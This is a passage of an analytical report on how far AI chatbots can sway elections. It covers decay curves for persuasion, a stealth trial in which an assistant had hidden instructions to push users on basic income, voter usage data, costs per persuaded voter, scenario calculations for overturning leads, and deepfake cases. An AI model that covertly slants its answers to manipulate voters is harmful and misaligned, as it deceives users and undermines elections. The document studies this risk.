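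Politeness towards the researchers may also have inflated the immediate effects. Nature Asia's summary of the election trials says participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the paper's supplement, the researchers told participants in the American trial that the AI was neutral and that the study was about how humans and AI interact, and explained the AI's real instructions afterwards. People who believed what they were first told had less reason to please anybody by moving towards Harris or Trump. They may also have trusted the chatbot more than they would trust one carrying a campaign's logo, in which case a real campaign should expect a smaller effect.

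Comparisons between versions of a chatbot provide better evidence that the persuasion was real. Participants could guess a chatbot's purpose as easily whether it was slow or fast, and whether or not it used facts, yet the versions with more information moved people considerably more. The effect that remained after several months is also hard to explain as politeness. If politeness did inflate the first measurement, a larger share of the real persuasion lasted than was measured. For example, if 3 of the 12.9 points were politeness, the real effect would have fallen from 9.9 points to 1.9, leaving 19 per cent instead of 14.

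### One curve for all of this?

The two British policy trials can show which kind of decay curve is plausible. The middle of the range for one month is 39 per cent of the initial effect remaining. An exponential curve through that point loses 61 per cent of the remaining effect every month, so after ten months it leaves 0.39^10, or less than 0.01 per cent. The power curve that Hill and colleagues fitted to television ads, (1 + *t*)^(−*d*) with *t* in days, passes through the same point if *d* is about 0.27. After 300 days it leaves 301^(−0.27), or about 21 per cent.

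An immediate effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point after ten months under the exponential curve and to 2.7 points under the power curve. Only the 2.7-point figure is within the expert trial's interval.

A third pattern fits slightly better. More than half of the effect might vanish within a day, as people stop agreeing out of politeness and forget the arguments, while the rest halves about every six months. The table compares the three patterns.

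| Time since the conversation | Exponential | Power | Fast loss, then slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 97% | 83% | 44% |
| 1 week | 80% | 57% | 43% |
| 30 days | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 300 days | under 0.01% | 21% | 14% |

All of these curves combine results from different people, topics and AI models, so they are rough guides. The warmth trial, with 11 to 21 per cent of the effect left after a week, is far below every curve, and the conspiracy trial is far above them. The American election trial is closer. The power curve predicts that 36 per cent of the effect remains after 41 days, and the trial measured 26 to 34 per cent during a hard-fought campaign. A proper test would randomly assign people in the same trial to follow-ups after one day, three days, a week and a month.

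The first month after a conversation matters most for elections, but the estimates are weakest there because none of these trials re-interviewed people about a candidate or policy less than a month afterwards. If a conversation a week before the vote initially moves opinion by 10 points, the three curves predict that 8.0, 5.7 or 4.3 points will remain on election day. The power curve, which gives the 5.7 figure, is a reasonable working estimate. It implies that the effect of an AI conversation has a half-life of about 12 days, compared with about two days for the presidential ads of 2000.

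## How often voters meet persuasive AI before they vote

The decay of an effect matters only for voters who had a persuasive conversation with a chatbot. In the trials of overt persuasion, researchers paid people to have one. In ordinary life, such a conversation happens only if the subject comes up and the chatbot argues a side before the person votes. The best measure so far of how often this happens comes from the stealth chatbot that Velez and colleagues ran for eight weeks in 2026.

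### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In June and July 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to sign up for a new AI assistant. Fewer than one in a thousand signed up. The assistant worked much like a commercial one: it could search the web, read files and talk aloud, and users could import their preferences from another chatbot. For the first four weeks, participants earned money for weekly tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to the assistant before it tried to persuade them. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

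On 4 August, the researchers randomly divided the 3,160 people still active into two groups. For 1,422 people, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against their existing position on universal basic income. The other 1,738 kept the ordinary assistant, and 632 of these had one overt conversation about basic income at the end. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

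The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have a firm view of it and because it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, taxes or household budgets. Their instructions allowed the assistant to raise the subject once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted.

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter an argument, but after five weeks only a third had seen basic income mentioned. They then gave every participant, including those with the ordinary assistant, an economics story in the daily news digest and suggested questions about money. By the end, 60 per cent of the stealth group had seen at least one mention. Without these changes, reaching that share would have taken about 11 more weeks.

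Even people who saw a mention of basic income read little about it. The assistant raised the policy in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, or roughly two per person over the eight weeks. It clearly argued its assigned side in only about 1.2 conversations per person because it often hedged, especially when it was supposed to argue against the policy. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat, so someone who had two stealth conversations read about half as much on the subject as someone who had the single overt one.

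Eight weeks of these remarks moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one overt conversation (1 point versus 21 on a yes/no question). The wording of the hidden instructions probably doesn't explain the gap. In July, the researchers had paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions either to stress social media's benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version, though also hidden, moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the remarks about basic income. Hidden persuasion can evidently have an effect when people spend a whole conversation on the subject.

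### Recent exposure and repeated exposure

The effect on basic income was larger among people who had recently talked about something relevant. The table shows the estimates for people who, shortly before the final survey, had an "opening", meaning a conversation in which the assistant could plausibly have raised the subject. Each row includes the people in the rows above it.

| Last opening before the survey | People | Effect (standard deviations) | Standard error |
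|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 289 | 0.122 | 0.055 |
| Within 24 hours | 623 | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| Within 7 days | 1,834 | 0.059 | 0.021 |
| Everyone | 2,566 | 0.034 | 0.018 |

If the estimate for the 24-hour group is right, the effect on everyone else was only about 0.013. Rapid decay would produce this pattern, which suggests that a hidden persuader would gain most from conversations in the day or two before someone votes. But Velez and colleagues ran this analysis after seeing the main results, and they did not randomly assign how recently people had an opening. People who often discuss money may be easier to persuade on this subject, or may have seen the arguments more often.

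More exposure did not produce a larger effect. The researchers used conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings each person would give the assistant. The third of the stealth group with the most predicted openings later had 1.87 persuasive conversations each on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The effect also did not build up over time. Estimates from seven weekly surveys ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, and none was statistically significant.

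One explanation is that a passing remark is too weak for a second one to add much. Another is that each small effect faded before the next remark, since people had on average one persuasive conversation in eight weeks. The trial was also too small to settle whether the effects accumulate. If 1.2 persuasive conversations produce an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, the extra 1.1 that the top third had should have added about 0.03, which is well within the margin of error for a comparison between thirds of the sample. The result is therefore evidence against a large cumulative effect but provides little evidence about a small one.

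### What users noticed, and what the trial leaves open

People in the stealth group agreed more strongly that the assistant was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and were a little less inclined to keep using it. The overt chat moved opinion about ten times as far as stealth persuasion, but it also raised people's sense of being persuaded about twelve times as much. On this evidence, a company could not persuade people more without becoming more conspicuous.

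But noticing did not lead people to leave. Stealth users trusted the assistant about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. Because they were paid to stay, though, the trial can't show how many dissatisfied customers would have switched to a competitor.

Several features of the trial probably made persuasion easier than it would be in a general election. Basic income has had supporters in both parties and little attention from politicians, whereas most voters in a presidential race already have a view of the candidates. Participants were paid to talk often, and the researchers added prompts that steered them towards the economy. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues or in prominent elections.

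Other features of the trial may have made persuasion harder. The researchers used only written instructions, while a company could train a model to persuade or have it draw on slanted sources. Participants had used the assistant for only about a month and knew the study might expose them to persuasive information. The researchers cancelled a second survey, planned for four weeks after the first, because the effect was so small. The trial therefore doesn't show how long the effect on views on basic income lasts.

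### How often people raise elections

A chatbot has the most opportunity to persuade when users bring up politics themselves. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 5.75 per cent of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, touched on politics, policy or social issues in the last full week of September. Only 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01 per cent, or roughly 25 conversations in a sample of 250,000, users asked whom or what to vote for. On Velez and colleagues' platform, 0.74 per cent of conversations in August and September concerned the midterms.

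These percentages understate reach because they count conversations rather than people. Participants in the stealth trial averaged about 64 conversations over eight weeks. If 0.51 per cent of conversations concern elections and they are spread evenly across users, about 28 per cent of people who have 64 conversations would have at least one about an election. The true share is lower, since some people return to politics repeatedly. By the same arithmetic, fewer than 1 per cent would ask for a voting recommendation.

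The figures also depend on what counts as politics. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of April and May data released by Anthropic, puts "politics and public record" at about 0.5 per cent of American conversations, the same as home furnishing. Anthropic's broader category in September was more than ten times as large. Only 3 per cent of the political conversations in the spring data ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half produced an explanation.

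People talk to AI about politics more as a vote approaches. Eight of the states with primaries in May had enough political conversations for Free Systems to compare them with 22 states that voted later. The primaries raised the share of conversations about politics by about 20 per cent, or 0.1 percentage points, while the share hardly changed in the other states. Eight states is a small sample, but there was no similar rise in related subjects such as geopolitics and personal finance. Free Systems extrapolated from Oregon, which had the highest turnout of the eight, and predicted that politics would reach about 0.7 per cent of conversations in November.

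Anthropic's figures for election day show a much steeper rise, though they use different categories. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5 per cent of American conversations on Claude's consumer app that day were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share, and that about 10 per cent touched on politics broadly. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that election-related activity reached just over 1 per cent of use in the weeks before the 2024 vote. That figure covers several weeks and includes use by businesses through other software, so comparing the two doesn't show how much election-day use has grown since 2024.

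All of this concerns one company's users, whom Anthropic's own software sorted into categories. ChatGPT's users may behave differently.

### Voters who choose the moment themselves

Campaigns have to guess when voters will be ready to listen, but voters who ask a chatbot about the ballot choose the time themselves, often because they have to decide soon. The answer may need to influence them for only a few hours, in which case decay offers almost no protection.

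NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours one September evening going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually voted Republican, but not for candidates from Donald Trump's movement, and asked about the issues he cared about. Other voters told NPR that they used chatbots to compare candidates for governor, check viral claims and research contests that get little news coverage. NPR also cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and about 42 per cent of those users said they searched for information with them. That is about a fifth of all adults, but it includes searches for any kind of information, and the survey doesn't show how many looked up candidates.

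The day before the election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. Mistakes about where or how to vote are especially harmful that late because voters have little time to discover them.

Anthropic found that most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. People were much more likely to ask for help choosing in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters often have no party label to rely on in these races and measures, and late persuasion has worked in such contests before, as with the leaflet about the North Carolina judge.

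Velez and colleagues doubt that people who raise politics with a chatbot are easy to influence, since they are likely to be the most politically engaged and to have the firmest views. That argument is good for a presidential race but weaker for a judicial election, where someone who follows national politics closely may never have heard of either candidate. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a judicial race is probably undecided.

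A chatbot may also reinforce such a voter's existing leaning. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select material that pushes people further the way they were already leaning, leaving them more confident without having learned much. This would not change a settled voter's choice, but it could keep someone with only a slight leaning from reconsidering. To measure any of these influences, researchers would have to let voters ask their own questions and randomise the answers.

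### Campaigns that send AI texts

Campaigns can also use AI to start conversations with voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who challenged a Republican congressman in West Virginia in 2026, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), published four days before the election, describes a growing number of campaigns doing the same. The campaigns give a language model approved material and instructions for talking with voters. These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what people care about and sometimes trying to change their minds.

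CBS News reports that early research suggests the approach can work. Thousands of conversations a day is a measure of reach, but only a randomised comparison would show how many votes a campaign gained. The effect may well be modest in contests with party labels, because Working America's canvassers had much the same kind of conversation and on average changed almost no votes late in general-election campaigns. Text messages are also easier to ignore than someone at the door.

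Campaigns may gain more from recording voters' replies to an AI than from the AI's persuasion. The Oregon letters about abortion rights worked because their senders had first surveyed voters to find the right recipients, which few campaigns could do. An AI that texts a large list of voters and records each reply could gather some of the same information cheaply, and a campaign could then send each person the one fact most likely to matter to them.

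### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues tried to compare the cost of chatbot conversations with that of ordinary advertising. They divided the cost of one contact by the effect that remained about five weeks later. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 points immediately. About 5 points remained at the follow-up, so the researchers assumed a lasting effect of 5 points for both.

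They then cut the advertising effect to a hundredth of that, because viewers at home pay less attention than paid participants, and left the chatbot effect unchanged. To measure the cost of starting a conversation, they advertised a chatbot on Meta's social networks, once with no reward and once with a $1 reward. They also calculated the cost of paying people on Prolific, a paid-survey website. The table shows the results.

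| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chat, recruited by advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chat, recruited by advertisement with $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chat, recruited through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives the range for chatbots in the published version as $48 to $75.

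The chatbot's cost advantage depends on discounting the advertisement's effect more heavily than the chatbot's. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would carry over to real life. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14, and the researchers used 1 per cent. At 14 per cent, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14 per cent, a conversation would cost between about $340 and $530 per persuaded voter.

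The low figure for advertisements is still defensible, since Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate from real election results, about $170 per vote, is much closer to $100 than to $7. But the 5-point effect for chatbots was measured on opinions about tuition fees, in December and January, with no campaign under way. In the 2024 presidential trial, one conversation moved preferences by 1 to 1.5 points, and perhaps a third of that remained after six weeks. If the lasting effect were 0.4 points, the same conversations would cost roughly $600 to $920 per vote. Chatbots might therefore be cost-effective in a ballot-measure campaign but not in a presidential one.

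Finding enough people to talk to is also hard. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would yield 5,500 votes on the researchers' assumptions. A YouTube campaign could reach 42 million people in a month and gain about 21,000 votes.

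Showing the Meta advertisements to 130 million adults would do better than that on paper, starting about 1.1 million conversations and gaining 57,000 votes. The researchers say this may be an upper bound, because their advertisements came from a university, and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other senders. A campaign would also have to reach over a hundred people for every one who talks, and it could not get the others to talk by advertising to them again. Conventional advertisements remain easier to scale, mainly because viewers don't have to start a conversation.

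Chen and colleagues' calculation doesn't apply to a company that already has voters using its chatbot, because it pays nothing to recruit them. They cite an estimate of 121 million daily users across six chatbots in March 2025. The computing for a conversation in their experiment cost about five cents. The stealth trial suggests that the main obstacles for such a company are that the right subject rarely comes up and that it risks being noticed.

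### Whether repetition can make up for decay

If each conversation costs only a few cents, an AI could in principle keep talking to the same voter until election day. How much the extra conversations would matter depends on whether their effects add up. Suppose a voter has one overt conversation a week for eight weeks, and each effect fades along the power curve that fits the British policy trials. If every conversation had its full effect, the total right after the last one would be about four times the effect of a single conversation. With the steeper curve for presidential television advertisements in 2000, it would be about twice. At the other extreme, each conversation might only restore what had faded since the last one, so the total effect after the eighth would be no larger than after the first.

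The evidence doesn't show which point between these extremes is most realistic. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them and form something like a relationship with them, but they tested only single conversations and so didn't measure this. In the stealth trial, the estimated effect was larger among people who trusted the assistant beforehand (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could easily be due to chance. That trial comes closest to testing repeated exposure, and it found no build-up, but the exposures were brief and far apart. The facts that make an overt conversation persuasive would also presumably run out, so a fourth conversation about the same candidate should have less effect than the first.

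The social media test gives some idea of how often an AI would have to repeat itself. Its effect fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 three weeks later, stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 from the fifth to the eighth week, and was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant after nine weeks. Between half and two-thirds of the effect remained after three weeks, although the margins of error are wide and the first measurement may have come some days after the conversations. At that rate, monthly reminders would preserve a good part of an effect, if reminders work at all.

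A campaign usually gets more for its money by reaching new people than by talking to the same people again. Eight conversations with one voter over seven weeks would have at most four times the effect of one conversation, while eight conversations with eight different voters just before the election would have eight times the effect, for the same recruitment cost. Repetition is worthwhile when a campaign has run out of willing people, or when bringing someone back costs much less than finding someone new. The second condition nearly always holds for an AI company, because its users come back every week for reasons unrelated to politics.

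## Which AI scenarios could change an election result

The experiments on reach, immediate effects and decay supply the terms of one calculation:

votes switched = voters reached × immediate effect on vote choice × surviving share on voting day − votes that rivals win back

A switch between the two leading candidates changes the margin by two votes, and a supporter who stays at home changes it by one.

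Suppose one candidate leads by 5,000 votes in an electorate of 1,000,000, and the rival campaign has a chatbot that switches 4 voters in every 100 conversations. That rate is in the middle of what Lin and colleagues found for a single conversation in Canada and Poland. If the campaign holds 10,000 conversations on the eve of the vote, it switches 400 votes and cuts the lead by 800. If it holds them a month earlier and a third of the effect survives, it switches about 133 votes and cuts the lead by about 267.

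To erase the whole lead, the campaign needs 2,500 voters to switch. That takes 62,500 conversations (2,500 / 0.04), or one voter in sixteen, if the effect doesn't fade. If the campaign holds the conversations a month before the election, it needs 187,500, or nearly one voter in five.

### Allowing for resistance

A rate of four switches per 100 conversations is too high for a contest like the 2024 American presidential race, where talking once with each of 100 voters moved 1 to 1.5 of them. Human canvassers moved even fewer voters late in general elections. The table repeats the calculation with other effects from earlier experiments.

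| Switches per 100 voters contacted | Origin of the figure | Contacts needed if nothing fades | Contacts needed a month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaflet for a North Carolina judge, with no party label on the ballot | 27,800 | 83,300 |
| 4 | Chatbots in Canada and Poland | 62,500 | 187,500 |
| 1.25 | Chatbots in the 2024 American presidential race | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| 0.58 | Late calls and visits in American general elections | 431,000 | 1,290,000 |
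| 0.13 | All late campaign contact in American general elections | 1,920,000 | 5,770,000 |

Three of these figures are larger than the whole electorate, so in those cases a campaign could not overturn the lead even if it talked to every voter. The effect on votes matters more than any other input here because estimates of it differ so much. Those in the table differ by a factor of about 70, while the share of the effect that survives after a month is uncertain by a factor of perhaps two.

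The formula requires an effect on votes, but published results often measure something else. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Those points are on a 100-point preference scale and cover only one side's supporters, so reading them as votes per 100 conversations would overstate the gain by a factor of two or three.

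The last term, the votes that rivals win back, could cancel the rest. Both sides can use the same AI models, and if the leading candidate holds 40,000 equally effective conversations, the challenger needs 102,500 instead of 62,500, because only the difference counts. Subtracting the votes won back by ordinary advertising would count them twice, because the one-third of the persuasive effect that survives was measured in people who lived through the next 41 days of a presidential campaign. Only a reply aimed at the AI's own arguments would need to be subtracted separately.

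### Four scenarios compared

The table applies the same 5,000-vote lead to four ways of using AI. Ranges in the table run from 4 switches per 100 conversations to 1.25.

| Scenario | What decides it | What erasing the lead would take |
|---|---|---|
| One round of persuasion, five to ten months ahead | Surviving share | 446,000 conversations, even at 4 switches per 100 |
| Conversations in the last two weeks | Immediate effect that late | 106,000 to 339,000 conversations |
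| An assistant that leans one way for months | How many users ask it about the contest shortly before voting | 62,500 to 200,000 such conversations |
| A false story released too late to rebut | How many people it reaches before they vote | 2,500 people switching, or 5,000 staying at home |

### One round of persuasion, months ahead

The figure of 446,000 conversations relies on the British trial that compared AI with expert persuaders, in which 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. The margin of error runs from 3 to 26 per cent, so the number of conversations could be anywhere from about 240,000 to 2 million. The trial also covered policies that were not being contested in a campaign. In the 2016 Ohio Senate race, canvassers gained nearly 6 points in August, but none of that gain was detectable later in the campaign.

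Most of the opinion change a campaign produces by talking to voters in June will therefore be gone by November. The scenario can't be dismissed completely, mainly because half the effect of a 2012 French canvass lasted two years. If half of a chatbot's effect lasted until the vote, 125,000 conversations would be enough to change the result. No trial of AI persuasion about candidates or policies has found effects that last nearly that well.

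Early persuasion makes more sense when people can act on it at once, for example by voting in a primary, donating or signing a petition, because the effect then has no time to fade.

### Conversations in the last two weeks

Decay is a smaller obstacle if a campaign spreads its conversations evenly over the last 14 days. On the power curve that fits the British policy trials, an average of 59 per cent of the effect survives until election day, and people who vote early retain more of it when they vote. At 4 switches per 100 conversations, the campaign needs about 106,000 conversations, a little over half as many as it would need a month ahead.

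The effect of late conversations is much less certain, and could be anywhere from 4 voters switched in 100 to almost none. The trials in Canada and Poland took place closer to the vote than the American one and found larger effects, but American canvassers have achieved little late in campaigns. The American trial measured 1.25 voters switched per 100 two months before the vote. If that effect was small because voters had already heard so much about both candidates, a chatbot should do even worse in the last fortnight of a presidential campaign. At 0.58 per 100, the average for late human contact, the campaign would need over 400,000 conversations.

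Campaigns have struggled to get voters to talk to persuasive chatbots. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), an essay published two weeks after the American midterm elections, cites a campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 per cent of the people it targeted replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. If a campaign texted all million voters and got the same reply rate, it would receive 17,000 replies. Even if every reply became a conversation as persuasive as those in Canada and Poland, which is a very generous assumption, the campaign would switch 680 votes and cut the lead by 1,360. If only the conversations of an hour or more were that persuasive, it would switch between 70 and 140 votes.

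Social media advertising does no better. At the response rate Chen and colleagues measured, advertising to a million adults would start about 8,500 conversations. At 4 switches per 100 conversations, that would produce 340 switches, or about 100 at the American rate, before any decay. A campaign could easily afford 62,500 conversations, which would cost between $150,000 and $230,000 at Chen and colleagues' recruitment prices, but it couldn't persuade enough people to have them.

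### An assistant that leans one way for months

The company that runs a popular assistant already has an audience of voters. In Velez and colleagues' eight-week trial, stealth persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes/no question. This figure can be used directly in the formula because it is an average over everyone who had the assistant, including people who never saw an argument. If 200,000 of the million voters used such an assistant, stealth persuasion would switch 2,000 of them and move the margin by 4,000 votes, most of the lead.

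That estimate is too high for a company trying to elect a particular candidate. The trial's assistant argued against whatever each person already thought, so it could have changed anyone's mind. An assistant that favours one candidate cannot gain votes from people who already support that candidate. If they are half of its users, the gain falls to about 1,000 switches. The 1-point estimate was also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

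The subject of the persuasion reduces the estimate more. One overt conversation moved people by 21 points on basic income, but by 1 to 1.5 points on the choice between Harris and Trump. If the effect of stealth persuasion shrinks in the same proportion, it falls from 1 point to about 0.06, and about 120 of 200,000 users would switch. Nobody has tested whether the two effects shrink together, but people are unlikely to be as easy to move on a presidential race as on basic income.

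A slanted assistant would probably gain more from voters who ask it about the election. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises a meeting of researchers held just before the midterms. It cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8 per cent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In an electorate of a million, that would be about 80,000 people.

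Suppose half of them use the same slanted assistant, and each has a conversation that works as well as overt persuasion did in the trials. At 1.25 switches per 100, 500 of those 40,000 people switch, which changes the margin by 1,000 votes. At 4 per 100, the margin changes by 3,200. Both are upper limits, because most people want facts rather than advice, and an assistant has little room to argue when the question is about a date. Jonathan Nagler, a political scientist at New York University, told the meeting that users asked factual questions, such as when the election was, much more often than they asked for judgements, such as whom to vote for.

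These users tend to ask shortly before they vote, so little of the effect fades. Slanted answers in earlier months may add almost nothing, since the effect of repeated remarks did not build up in the stealth trial. A company trying to influence a result could therefore limit the slant to the last weeks, or to the closest states, where far fewer users could notice it.

### Contests without a party label

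All four scenarios become easier when voters can't rely on a party cue. The immediate effect of persuasion is larger, around 9 points for the North Carolina leaflet, and rivals win back less of it because few candidates for a judgeship have the money to respond. Lin and colleagues also found large effects from conversations about the Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, held in the last week of the campaign.

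In a non-partisan contest with 20,000 voters and a lead of 100 votes, 50 voters switching sides would erase the lead. At 9 switches per 100 conversations, that would take about 560 conversations. Recruiting that many people would cost roughly $1,300 to $2,000, but advertising at the response rate that Chen and colleagues measured would bring in only about 170 of the 20,000 voters. Someone trying to win this way would have to knock on doors, pay people to talk or find another way to get their attention.

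Nobody has to recruit voters to use an assistant they already consult, whereas in the presidential example a campaign has to recruit an implausible number of people. If 8 per cent of the 20,000 ask a chatbot about the election, that is 1,600 people, and if a third of them ask about this contest, it is about 530. At 9 switches per 100 conversations, slanted answers would switch 48 votes and change the margin by 96, almost exactly the lead. This is only an indication of scale, because the 9-point figure has a wide margin of error and comes from a leaflet rather than a chatbot.

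The contests most vulnerable to persuasive AI are those with few voters, little news coverage and no party label. Ballot measures in large states are less exposed, because both sides often spend heavily on them.

### A false story released too late to rebut

A lie told two days before an election has almost no time to fade, and its target has almost no time to win voters back. The surviving share is close to 100 per cent and the last term of the formula is close to zero, so the lie's effect on the result depends almost entirely on its reach and immediate effect.

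Suppose a fake recording damages the candidate who leads by 5,000 votes. If 50,000 voters hear it and half of them support that candidate, one in ten of those supporters would have to switch to the opponent to erase the lead, or one in five would have to stay at home. If 500,000 hear it, only one supporter in a hundred would have to switch. But a fake usually reaches half the electorate in two days only if news organisations and prominent politicians repeat it, and wide attention also brings denials. A fake that stays in private messages may avoid rebuttal but reaches fewer people. Either kind comes too late to affect people who have already voted, a group that included more than half of American voters in 2024.

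AI matters to this scenario mainly because it makes convincing fake evidence easy to produce. A deepfake is audio or video, made or altered with AI, of something that never happened. The best-known cases are well documented, but researchers know very little about their effects on votes.

### Slovakia, September 2023

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss election fraud with Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper *Denník N*. The conversation never took place. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traced the recording through social networks and chain emails and reported that tens of thousands of people heard it.

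The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* reports that the recording appeared during the 48 hours before the election, when Slovak law bans campaigning and polling. This made it harder to respond. Tódová thought the fake was crude, with unnatural pauses, but friends told her that educated colleagues believed it. Well-known figures, including a former judge and a former member of parliament, shared it. CEDMO's *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia* reports that police later questioned the former member, Peter Marček, who said he did not know what a deepfake was.

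Smer-SD, the party of Robert Fico, then beat Progressive Slovakia by 23 per cent to 18, although exit polls had put it several points behind. Many commentators linked the recording to the result. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, a paper written in early 2024, makes the strongest version of this claim, that the recording played a key role in rousing disenchanted voters. It describes its analysis as speculative because the data were not available.

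The exit polls are poor evidence for that claim. Exit pollsters interview people who have just voted, so anyone the recording had persuaded would already have voted differently and, if honest, would have reported that vote. A late change of mind can explain why a result differs from polls taken the week before, but not from an exit poll. More likely, the exit polls missed some Smer-SD voters.

The size of the gap also counts against the claim. About 3 million people voted, so 5 points is roughly 150,000 votes. If 100,000 people heard the recording, three-quarters of them would have had to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer-SD to produce that gap, since each switch changes it by two votes. The audience may have been larger, because nobody can see how often people forwarded the file privately, but it would have to have been much larger to change the conclusion.

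The targeted party didn't think it had lost votes. Its vice-president, Tomáš Valášek, told a reporter that the party's analysis showed it doing better among undecided voters in the last days of the campaign, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. This is modest evidence, because a party has reasons to say this and the analysis is not public. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, think the case raises more useful questions about encrypted messaging, low public trust and politicians who spread fakes. CEDMO, a research group that monitors disinformation in central Europe, found no significant interference from AI-made disinformation in Slovakia's presidential and European elections the following year.

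### New Hampshire, January 2024

Before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters received phone calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for the November election. *Combatting deepfakes* (2024), a policy paper, describes the calls as interference in the primary. The lie was about voting rules rather than a candidate, since people who vote in a primary can still vote in November.

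Biden's name was not on the ballot, but he won easily through write-in votes, so the call did not change the winner. Researchers could have estimated whether it kept anyone at home by matching a list of the numbers called to public turnout records, then comparing people who received the call with similar people who didn't. This would not have been a randomised experiment, and accounts of the case include no such estimate.

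An analysis by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found further attempts to reduce turnout with AI in elections throughout 2025.

### Ireland, October 2025

The best record of how a late fake spread is from Ireland. Days before the presidential election on 24 October 2025, a video imitating a bulletin by the national broadcaster RTÉ showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing. An imitation of a real correspondent then announced that the election would not take place and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would automatically become president. The video could have lost Connolly votes by making her supporters think she was no longer standing or that there was no election to vote in.

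The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reports that the video stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours, drew nearly 30,000 views and almost 200 shares, and came down two days before the vote. The head of Ireland's electoral commission later said that his staff had found it within minutes, according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. Both accounts can be true, because a platform may not remove a video as soon as someone finds it. Meta removed this one after the *Irish Independent* newspaper contacted it.

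Connolly won with 63 per cent of first-preference votes to Humphreys' 29, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that studies elections. Her lead was about 490,000 votes. If every one of the 30,000 views had come from a different Connolly supporter who then stayed at home, her lead would have fallen by about a sixteenth. She had led by 18 points in a poll published the week before. The fake may have had some effect, but it could not have changed this result. In a race with a lead of 5,000, the same video could have changed the outcome if it had kept one viewer in six at home.

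Another late campaign in the same election may have changed far more ballots. Social media posts urged people to spoil their ballots. Some of the posts claimed without evidence that the vote was rigged, and some used AI-generated material. Voters spoiled 213,738 ballots, 12.9 per cent of those cast. But only two candidates were still running, and many voters may have spoiled their ballots because they disliked both. International IDEA does not estimate how many would have done so without the posts.

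### The American midterms of 2026

By late October 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) had reported more than 200 AI-made commercials, but their effect on votes was still unknown. One controversy concerned a deepfake in the Texas contest between Ken Paxton and James Talarico. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported that experts worried voters would start to doubt real footage as well as fall for fakes.

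A case in Oregon shows that accusations of fakery can create doubt too. Democrats there complained of a deepfake of a county candidate, and a prominent news outlet reported that it had gone viral across the country. The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake — then the evidence fell apart* (2026) describes how the evidence then collapsed. A false accusation of fakery is also hard to correct in the last days of a campaign, and it can be made without AI.

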